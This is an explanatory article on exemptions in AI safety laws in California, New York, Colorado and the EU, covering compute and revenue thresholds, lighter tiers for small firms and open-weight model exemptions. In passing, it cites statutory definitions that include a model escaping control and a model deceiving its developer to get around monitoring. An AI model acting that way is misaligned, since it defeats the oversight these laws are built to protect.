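# Exemptions in AI safety law: whom they protect and where the obligations go

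## What an exemption is and where the duty goes

An exemption, or carve-out, in an AI safety law frees a party, a model or a use from some or all of the duties the law would otherwise impose. California, New York, Colorado and the European Union have all adopted laws on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2024, and each law includes exemptions. Small developers are the best-known beneficiaries. Other exemptions cover university researchers, publishers of freely downloadable models, companies that build products on another firm's model, or systems that were on sale before the law took effect.

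The duties are of two broad kinds. Some laws deal with the most capable models, known as frontier models, and with catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes of this kind and finds four measures in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Many also require reports of serious incidents. Colorado's legislation deals with everyday decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and mostly requires notices, explanations and a chance of human review. The EU AI Act covers both areas.

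### From training to use

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion). Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, though it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

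The laboratory can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can post them for anyone to download. If it posts them, the model is called open-weight, and the laboratory can no longer see who runs it, correct it or switch it off. A software company downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on old hiring records until it ranks job applicants well. Fine-tuning normally needs a tiny fraction of the original compute. An employer then licenses the ranking tool. A recruiter there works from the ranked list, and an applicant who has never seen the software receives a rejection.

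In this chain the laboratory is the developer, the software company a downstream modifier, the employer the deployer and the recruiter the user, but the statutes use their own labels. Under the EU AI Act, the laboratory is a "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The software company is also a provider, of the ranking tool. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes the software company a "developer" because it turned a general model into a tool for what the statute calls consequential decisions. The laboratory is probably not a developer under that bill, because the definition excludes the maker of a component that ends up in such a tool without the maker's actual knowledge. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applies only to the laboratory,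 and only if its training run crossed a compute threshold.

Some laws also cover other parties. The EU AI Act applies to importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* points out that small drafting choices decide whether a law covers a handful of frontier laboratories or nearly any business that modifies an AI system. These differences in scope matter when comparing exemptions. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted after the veto, has an exemption for deployers, because neither imposes duties on them.

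### Thresholds, express exemptions and lighter tiers

A legislature that wants to spare a small developer has three drafting devices available, and the developer may hardly notice the difference between them.

A scope threshold determines whom a law covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", whom they define by training compute. A company below the compute threshold is not covered, even though no clause mentions such companies.

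An express exemption removes a party, product or purpose that the law would otherwise cover. The Colorado General Assembly wrote several into its definition of "developer". They exempt a person who builds and uses a tool solely for research, a person who uses it only internally, an unknowing component maker, and an earlier developer whose system an unaffiliated company has altered in a way that changes its intended use. An express exemption placed in the definitions, as these are, is easy to mistake for part of the law's scope.

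A lighter tier leaves a party subject to the law but reduces its obligations. In 2026 the EU extended some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these companies get simplified documentation templates, more proportionate expectations about quality management, priority access to regulatory test environments and tailored caps on penalties.

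Many statutes combine these devices. New York's RAISE Act, for example, has a threshold and, above it, a tier with extra duties. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), every frontier developer in New York must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model and must notify the state within 72 hours of establishing that a critical safety incident has occurred. Only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue also exceeds a set amount, must publish a safety framework, send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, and file a statement about who owns it.

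The choice of legal device affects what a regulator can see. A company below a scope threshold files nothing, and the regulator may not know it exists. A company in a lighter tier still has some contact with the regulator. In New York, for example, smaller frontier developers must report accidents just as larger ones do. Express exemptions usually come with conditions, and a company that stops meeting them can lose the exemption. In Colorado, a research tool stops being exempt once someone uses it to decide a real person's application, so someone has to track how people use it.

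### Who holds the duty afterwards

The following sections identify whom each exemption relieves, which duties it relieves them of, and who holds each of those duties afterwards.

Exemptions have to be assessed one duty at a time. The RAISE Act, for example, relieves a frontier developer with modest revenue of the framework, the quarterly summaries and the ownership statement, but still requires the transparency report and the incident reports. It would therefore be wrong to describe that developer as exempt from the act.

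To the third question there are four possible answers:

- The duty stays upstream. A hospital that runs a chatbot built on a frontier model owes nothing under the RAISE Act, but the model's developer must still report critical safety incidents.
- The duty moves downstream. In Colorado, a company that turns another firm's system into a hiring tool takes on the developer's duty to document it, and the original firm drops out.
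- The duty falls back on general law. A developer too small for SB 53 publishes no transparency report, but a person whom its model injures can still sue it for negligence, the ordinary failure to take reasonable care.
- The duty disappears. Colorado's 2024 act required impact assessments of high-risk systems, and under the 2026 replacement that statute no longer requires them of anyone.

General law is only a partial substitute for AI safety law. A court applies the law of negligence after harm has occurred, when someone who can show who caused it brings a claim. Such a claim can lead to compensation, and the prospect of one may make a developer more careful, but it does not give a regulator a risk assessment to read before the product is on sale.

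Colorado's rewrite shows the difference in a single statute. The 2024 act required developers and deployers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new act drops those duties, along with the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general. A rejected applicant can still bring a claim under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. Under the new act, the court divides liability by relative fault, and developers are generally not liable for uses outside what they intended or documented. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* records that liability under the old law was joint and several, so a claimant could have recovered the full amount from either party. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* adds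 that the new act bars contracts that shift liability in ways inconsistent with the statutory division, so a large vendor cannot use its standard terms to shift its share to a small customer.

A duty can also stay in force but require much less because someone else is exempt. After a rejection, a Colorado employer has to give the applicant a way to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The Colorado General Assembly limited this to the information the employer receives from the developer under the act. If the developer is exempt from supplying that information, the employer has less to disclose, even though no provision exempts the employer.

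### Why legislatures write exemptions

The most common reason for an exemption is the cost of compliance. Much of the work of writing a safety framework or an impact assessment is the same for a company of ten people as for a company of ten thousand, so it takes up a larger share of the smaller company's resources. Governor Jared Polis raised a related objection when he signed Colorado's 2024 act, saying that it created a "complex compliance regime".

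A safety law may also protect the largest firms from competition if only they can afford to comply. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a federal bill that tiers duties by developer size, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Researchers have a separate claim to exemption, because rules written for commercial products can obstruct people who build systems to study them, including to find their faults. Low risk is another reason to exempt a system. Colorado's new act excludes calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls, and few people would want an explanatory notice about any of them.

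These reasons can support different exemptions, which is easy to miss when a bill's sponsors list them together. Cost is a reason to reduce a small firm's paperwork whatever its model can do, but the low-risk argument doesn't apply if the model is dangerous.

That gap gives rise to the usual objection to exemptions, which is that risk does not always follow size or intent. Newsom gave it as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, which he faulted for covering only the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that reportedly cost only $6 million. CSIS cautions that the training that led up to R1 seems to have cost much more, but it believes R1 prompted New York's legislators to include distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model,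 in an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The legislators removed that provision before the final text.

Good intentions, like small size, are not a reliable sign of safety. A university group may publish a model's weights so that others can check its results, but anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model for a purpose the group would not have approved. The group's own conduct is still research. Whether it is sensible to exempt the group depends a good deal on whether the law places any duty on the person who downloads the model.

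### The main laws in December 2026

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and parts of this one stalled. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department was late with an evaluation the order required. The delay held up a Federal Communications Commission proceeding to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

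Franklin's bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July 2026, would set uniform national standards for frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the same month that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They have made AI regulation a priority but face stiff opposition from the White House, according to *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though they think a federal standard has become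 possible.

Colorado's position is the least settled. The 2024 act was due to start in February 2026, but the state moved the date to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. The legislature then replaced the act, so it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), but the lawsuit may continue. The court barred the attorney general from enforcing the old act, or any replacement passed in the same session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

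The regulation amending the EU's AI Act is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, already apply.

| Law | Adoption | Status in December 2026 | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In force since 1 August 2024; duties start in stages | CSIS, Cooley |
| EU amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 | 8 July 2026 | In force since 27 July 2026 | Cuatrecasas, Cooley |
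| California SB 1047 | None: Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Never became law | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | CSIS, for the signing |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final amendment 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Wiley |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Replaced on 14 May 2026, before it took effect | Lowenstein Sandler, Morrison Foerster |
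| Colorado SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | Due to take effect 1 January 2027, subject to xAI's lawsuit | Davis Wright Tremaine |

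## Thresholds that spare small developers

California's two frontier bills and New York's RAISE Act all use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, but they combine it with different financial tests. SB 1047 used the cost of the training run, and the first version of the RAISE Act used the developer's spending on training. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act use the developer's revenue. The switch to revenue can exempt a rich laboratory with few customers from publishing a safety plan that the earlier tests would have required.

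### From the cost of training to the size of sales

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), as both houses passed it, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Developers would have estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own chips could not have claimed a lower figure.

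The bill would have imposed all its developer duties on any developer above both thresholds, regardless of income, so a start-up above them with no customers would have had the same duties as Google. Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

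Cheaper computing would have taken some developers out of the bill's scope, because a run could pass the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and still cost less than the $100 million threshold. The two thresholds matched at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. At half that price, a run would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

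SB 53, which the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote after the veto, has no cost test. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The company's later fine-tuning of the model counts towards the total. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Without a cost test, cheaper hardware has the opposite effect and brings smaller companies in. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects more models to cross the compute line over time as hardware gets cheaper and investment grows.

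The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from that September, records that an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million and that late amendments raised it to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and required developers below the new threshold to publish only a much shorter report. The committee's explanation is political and does not rest on a finding that developers with less than $500 million in sales build safer models.

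New York followed California in adopting a revenue test. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, explains that the legislature had first defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It chose spending because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the switch to revenue narrows the group with the heavier duties. The legislature's reason for measuring spending is still a good argument against the revenue test.

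### What changes when the test measures income

Suppose investors put $3 billion into a laboratory that spends several hundred million dollars training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. SB 1047 would have applied in full, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated the laboratory as a large developer. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, it is in the lower tier because money from investors is not revenue. It stays there however much it raises, unless an affiliate has large sales. A company that has trained a frontier model and sells $600 million of AI services a year is in the upper tier, even if it operates at a heavy loss.

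Neither statute defines gross revenue. Ordinary sales clearly count, but a developer has to work out for itself whether to include research grants or large advance payments from a customer that is also an investor.

A laboratory with no sales may have even fewer obligations than its tier suggests. A developer must publish the basic transparency report only when it deploys a model, which both statutes define as making it available to a third party. A laboratory that keeps its model in-house, perhaps to speed up its own research, never has to publish one. California separately requires regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only from large frontier developers. The revenue test therefore exempts laboratories with no sales, even though they may use their models only in-house. The Assembly committee thought the summaries particularly important because the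 most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

Revenue is usually easier to establish than training cost, because it can be read from a company's accounts, while an estimate of training cost depends on assumptions about market prices. Revenue is also a rough guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department. However, it can be hard to know in advance. A developer planning a long training run knows how much compute it will use, but it may not know its revenue for the year before release.

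After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics and policy experts, for advice on what to regulate. The group called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". It warned that they could miss small organisations with influential and risky models and catch big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, because a bank with billions in revenue has no duties under it until it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It only partly addresses the first, since small organisations still have the basic duties if they cross that threshold.

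### SB 53's duties, one by one

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

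| Matter | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report at release | Basic facts, such as a contact route, release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
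| Internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
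| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish staff responsible for safety incidents who report serious dangers or violations; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The main requirement in the upper tier is the framework, in which a developer describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about that risk, whether outsiders test the model, how it guards unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The statute constrains developers by requiring them to follow what they have written, and doesn't say how safe a model must be.

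The duties that still apply below the revenue threshold are much weaker than a list of them suggests. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, limits the attorney general's penalties in the same way and rules out private lawsuits for violations of the act. Both statutes leave other law in place, and a California employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

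New York's framework and transparency report requirements match California's, but its 72-hour deadline for incident reports is much shorter and its act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster notes.

When a developer is below the revenue line, the duties in the right-hand column do not pass to anyone else. SB 53 places none of them on the cloud company that rents out the chips, the businesses that use the model or an outside auditor. SB 1047 would at least have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down their runs. Under SB 53, if the developer is small, nobody has a statutory duty to:

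- decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection;
- publish the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment;
- set out a plan for keeping unreleased weights from thieves, and follow it;
- tell the state about assessed risks from a model in internal use.

A careful developer may do all of this anyway, but one that doesn't will also report incidents less reliably. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. Incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and a developer that doesn't test or monitor for deception is unlikely to discover any. In New York, the period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the same problem arises.

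### A company that grows past the line

Suppose a company with no affiliates trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and offers it in both California and New York. Its revenue is less than $500 million in 2025, then $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027.

| Year | Revenue that counts | Status | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2025: below $500 million | Frontier developer | California: basic report at release, incident reports, rules on false statements and whistleblowers. New York: none yet |
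| 2027 | 2026: $450 million | Frontier developer | California: unchanged. New York: basic report at release, incident reports within 72 hours, rule on false statements |
| 2028 | 2027: $900 million | Large frontier developer | Both states: framework, fuller reports, internal-use summaries, exposure to penalties. California: anonymous internal channel. New York: ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs |

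If the company's sales arrive evenly through 2027, its revenue for the year reaches $500 million in late July. Its duties do not change until 1 January 2028, more than five months later. Neither statute gives it a grace period after that, so it needs a finished framework by that date. In New York it also needs a current disclosure statement to keep developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and the regulator can charge it $1,000 for each day without one.

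The company's reporting duties also depend on when it releases a model. If it launches a new model in December 2027, it needs to publish only the basic facts, but if it waits until January 2028, it must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It does not have to expand the December report unless it releases a substantially modified version of that model, though its new framework must apply to the older model too. If revenue fell to $400 million in 2028, the company would return to the lower tier in 2029, even with the same models.

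The year-by-year question would not have arisen under SB 1047. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the training run would have cost $200 million, so the law would have required the company to have a safety protocol and a means of shutdown before training began.

### Lighter paperwork in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, small providers keep their substantive duties but have simpler ways to show compliance and face lower maximum fines.

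Most of this relief concerns high-risk AI systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amending regulation, takes its size categories from existing Commission recommendations. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover, according to ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology companies that lobbied for their inclusion. The company in the worked example, with revenue of $450 million, counts as small in California but is too large for either EU category.

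| Relief | SME | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to the firm's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified compliance with some parts of quality management | Yes, if it has no partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Priority access to the EU-level regulatory test environment | Yes | Yes |
| Lower of the two fine ceilings for most breaches | Yes | Yes |
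| Lower of the two fine ceilings for prohibited practices | Yes | No |

For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the cap is now the lower of the two, so a small mid-cap with turnover of €100 million can be fined at most €3 million. For a prohibited practice, such as offering an app designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, the cap is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The higher figure still applies to small mid-caps here, so the same company can be fined up to €35 million.

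The simplified form allows a shorter description of a system but still covers every required subject, and the bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept it. Quality management may be smaller in scale, but the regulation requires the same rigour and level of protection from every provider. ACT welcomed the changes but complained that they leave most of the cost in place, citing Commission assessments that put compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros.

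Lawmakers included small mid-caps because a firm that outgrew the SME category used to face the full rules for large companies at once, although it had much the same difficulty with paperwork as before. Under the amendment, firms can grow larger before the full rules apply. The regulation's preamble also says that the duty to ensure staff understand AI was especially burdensome for smaller enterprises, and this concern led lawmakers to weaken the duty for providers and deployers of every size. They must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

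None of this applies to the rules for general-purpose AI models, as ACT also complains. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk, regardless of its developer's revenue. The regulator can consider other evidence, including test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the compute threshold. If a laboratory with thirty employees and no sales trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offered it in both places, it would face the strictest model duties in Europe, while California would require only a page of basic facts.

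### The argument over size

SB 53's preamble says the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Anthropic, one of the large laboratories the bill would regulate, argued similarly in its letter of support that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

Both statements justify the compute threshold better than the revenue threshold. A company in SB 53's lower tier has already trained a model past 10^26 operations, or has started to. The legislature chose that figure to mark the frontier, so it is hard to describe the company as behind the frontier, and it makes no sense to excuse it as unlikely to build a powerful model. The cost argument is the only remaining justification for the revenue threshold.

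That argument is weaker for frontier developers than for most small firms. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, told the working group that the danger to innovation is greater in fields such as health care, where many start-ups are trying AI, than in frontier development, where a few large actors receive large, stable investments. If a training run costs $100 million, writing a safety framework is likely to take a small part of the budget. Following one could cost more, for example if a developer has to delay a release under its own rules while a competitor goes ahead. The cost argument will also become stronger if computing becomes cheap enough for truly small companies to afford 10^26 operations.

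The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the size test. In a joint letter, they argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk, and cited DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build powerful models. They overstated the exemption, since the amended bill still placed basic duties on frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. If the reported cost of DeepSeek's R1 model is anywhere near right, its training run was probably far below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not apply to it whatever DeepSeek's revenue. That makes R1 better evidence against relying on compute than against the size test.

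The groups' members include very large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same obligations. Anthropic had less to gain commercially from sparing its smaller competitors, though an exemption made the bill easier to pass, and Anthropic said it already followed the practices the bill would require. The groups' point about risk does not depend on their motives, and the legislature made nearly the same point in SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

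Weil, Arnold and colleagues suggested reducing the conflict by using compute, rather than thresholds based on the developer, as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do. They also supported lighter tiers for smaller companies, which might report to the state without carrying out every evaluation required of large ones. SB 53 has the tiers but not the capability tests, so a small developer whose model proved dangerous in testing would stay in the lower tier until its sales grew.

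### Who is in the lower tier

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies were between the tiers in 2026. SB 53 creates no register of frontier developers. New York will publish a list, but only of large developers that have filed their disclosure statements. A smaller developer has to publish its basic report, but the report need not state its compute or revenue. To identify such a company, an outsider would need a reliable estimate of the compute used in a training run and the accounts of a company that may be private.

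The Assembly committee named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek as makers of frontier models. The three American companies are well above the revenue threshold, and DeepSeek's R1 was probably below the compute threshold. Well-funded laboratories with few sales are the natural candidates for the lower tier, which covers developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue one. But being well funded does not mean they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the lower tier may have very few members. If so, abolishing it would have saved little in compliance costs, and keeping it relieves only developers that have already spent heavily on a frontier model.

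### Keeping the thresholds current

All these thresholds will become outdated. The Assembly committee pointed out that as training methods improve, a developer may need less compute to produce a model capable of catastrophic harm. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of official reports. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 2026.

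The department can only recommend changes to the thresholds, and making them requires a new statute. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its compute threshold each year, although Weil, Arnold and colleagues wrote that the final bill allowed no updates beyond inflation adjustments. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but the September amendments removed it. In New York, the regulator can suggest changes in an annual report from 2028 and add some reporting requirements by rule, but the act itself sets the revenue and compute figures.

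The department's instructions allow it to recommend a different test. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance which rules will apply, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition where that suits the act's purposes. Under the statute, the upper tier is meant to cover "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with billions from investors is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could recommend counting funding or training costs alongside revenue. SB 53 does not index the $500 million threshold to inflation, so its real value will slowly fall until the legislature acts.

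The proposed federal FRONTIER Act keeps tiers by developer size, much as the states do. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and instead applies to companies by name. A named company knows it is covered without measuring its compute or waiting for its financial accounts, and it cannot leave the list by keeping its sales below a threshold. But a new laboratory with an equally capable model has no commitments under the accord until it joins, and if its revenue is low, it has only the basic state duties in the meantime.

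## Exemptions for open-weight models

The EU AI Act also relieves some developers of obligations based on how they release their work, regardless of their size. It has separate exemptions for AI systems and general-purpose AI models released under free and open-source licences. Neither covers the most powerful open models, and publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is not enough to qualify for either. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no general exemption for open-weight models.

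### Systems and models

In the AI Act, a model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

Article 2(12), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, with some large exceptions. The Act still applies if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under Article 5, which contains the outright prohibitions, or Article 50. Article 50 sets transparency rules for systems that, among other things, talk to people, generate synthetic images or text, or recognise emotions, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI 16 open source artificial intelligence*. An open-source chatbot must therefore tell people that they are talking to a machine, and an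 open-source hiring tool will have to meet the full high-risk rules when they start in December 2027.

That leaves systems on which the Act imposes very little anyway, such as a program that sorts holiday photographs. The exemption relieves its publisher of little more than the duty to support its staff's understanding of AI. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, calls the exemption "very limited in scope". She also criticises the Act for not defining an open-source system, an omission she thinks encourages companies to release "openish" ones.

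A publisher can lose this exemption by describing a system carelessly. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft Commission guidance from May 2026 treats a system with many possible uses as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A volunteer who posts a document-ranking program "for any purpose" may therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, even if they never considered that it could be used in recruitment.

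The exemption for general-purpose models, in Article 53(2), gives providers more relief. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended, lists four duties for providers of these models and waives two of them for open models. Article 54 adds a fifth duty for providers outside the EU and also waives it for open models.

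| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
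| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this split. Open models support research and economic growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information about usage has already disclosed much about its model. But publishing these does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider respected copyright, so the last two duties in Article 53 still apply.

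The same reasoning explains why a systemic-risk model gets no exemption. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, and an open licence does not replace any of that work. Publication may let other people test the model, but it does not oblige them to, and the weights are already public by the time they find a fault.

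Article 53(2) has no size test, so a company with billions in revenue gets the same relief as a group of volunteers, as long as its model does not pose systemic risk. The waiver of the EU representative requirement matters most for Chinese developers, which publish many of the leading open models. A Chinese company with a qualifying model still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but the regulator has no representative in the EU to contact if either is missing.

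### What counts as open

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's fairly strict reading, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement for commercial use or for products with more than a certain number of users. A licence can still require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. It can also restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

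To qualify for the exemption, the provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model. That information must at least cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and cannot do, and what a company needs to build it into a product.

The guidelines set strict licence terms but do not require the provider to publish its training data or code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, requires much more disclosure about training. De Gregorio (2025) pointed out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that a strict definition would disqualify most open-weight models, while a loose one might let risky models escape scrutiny.

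Payment can also disqualify a model. The exemption does not cover a model that is free for academics but not for businesses, or one that people can reach only through the developer's paid website. Nor does it cover a model available only through a free website that shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data normally counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for security and gains nothing from it. A company can give away the weights and sell optional extras, such as technical support or an enhanced version, without losing the exemption.

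Three licences show how these conditions work.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, copy and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. These terms meet the exemption's licence conditions.

Llama 4 is an open-weight model, but Article 53(2) does not relieve Meta of the documentation duties because its licence is too restrictive. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, and the guidelines list user thresholds of this kind among the terms that disqualify a model. Meta's use policy also withholds the licence from people and companies based in the EU.

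Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a harder case. Its modified MIT licence requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. The guidelines allow a licence to require credit for the developer, but not to restrict use based on the number of users. Since large companies can still use Kimi K2 without paying or asking permission, the licence probably qualifies.

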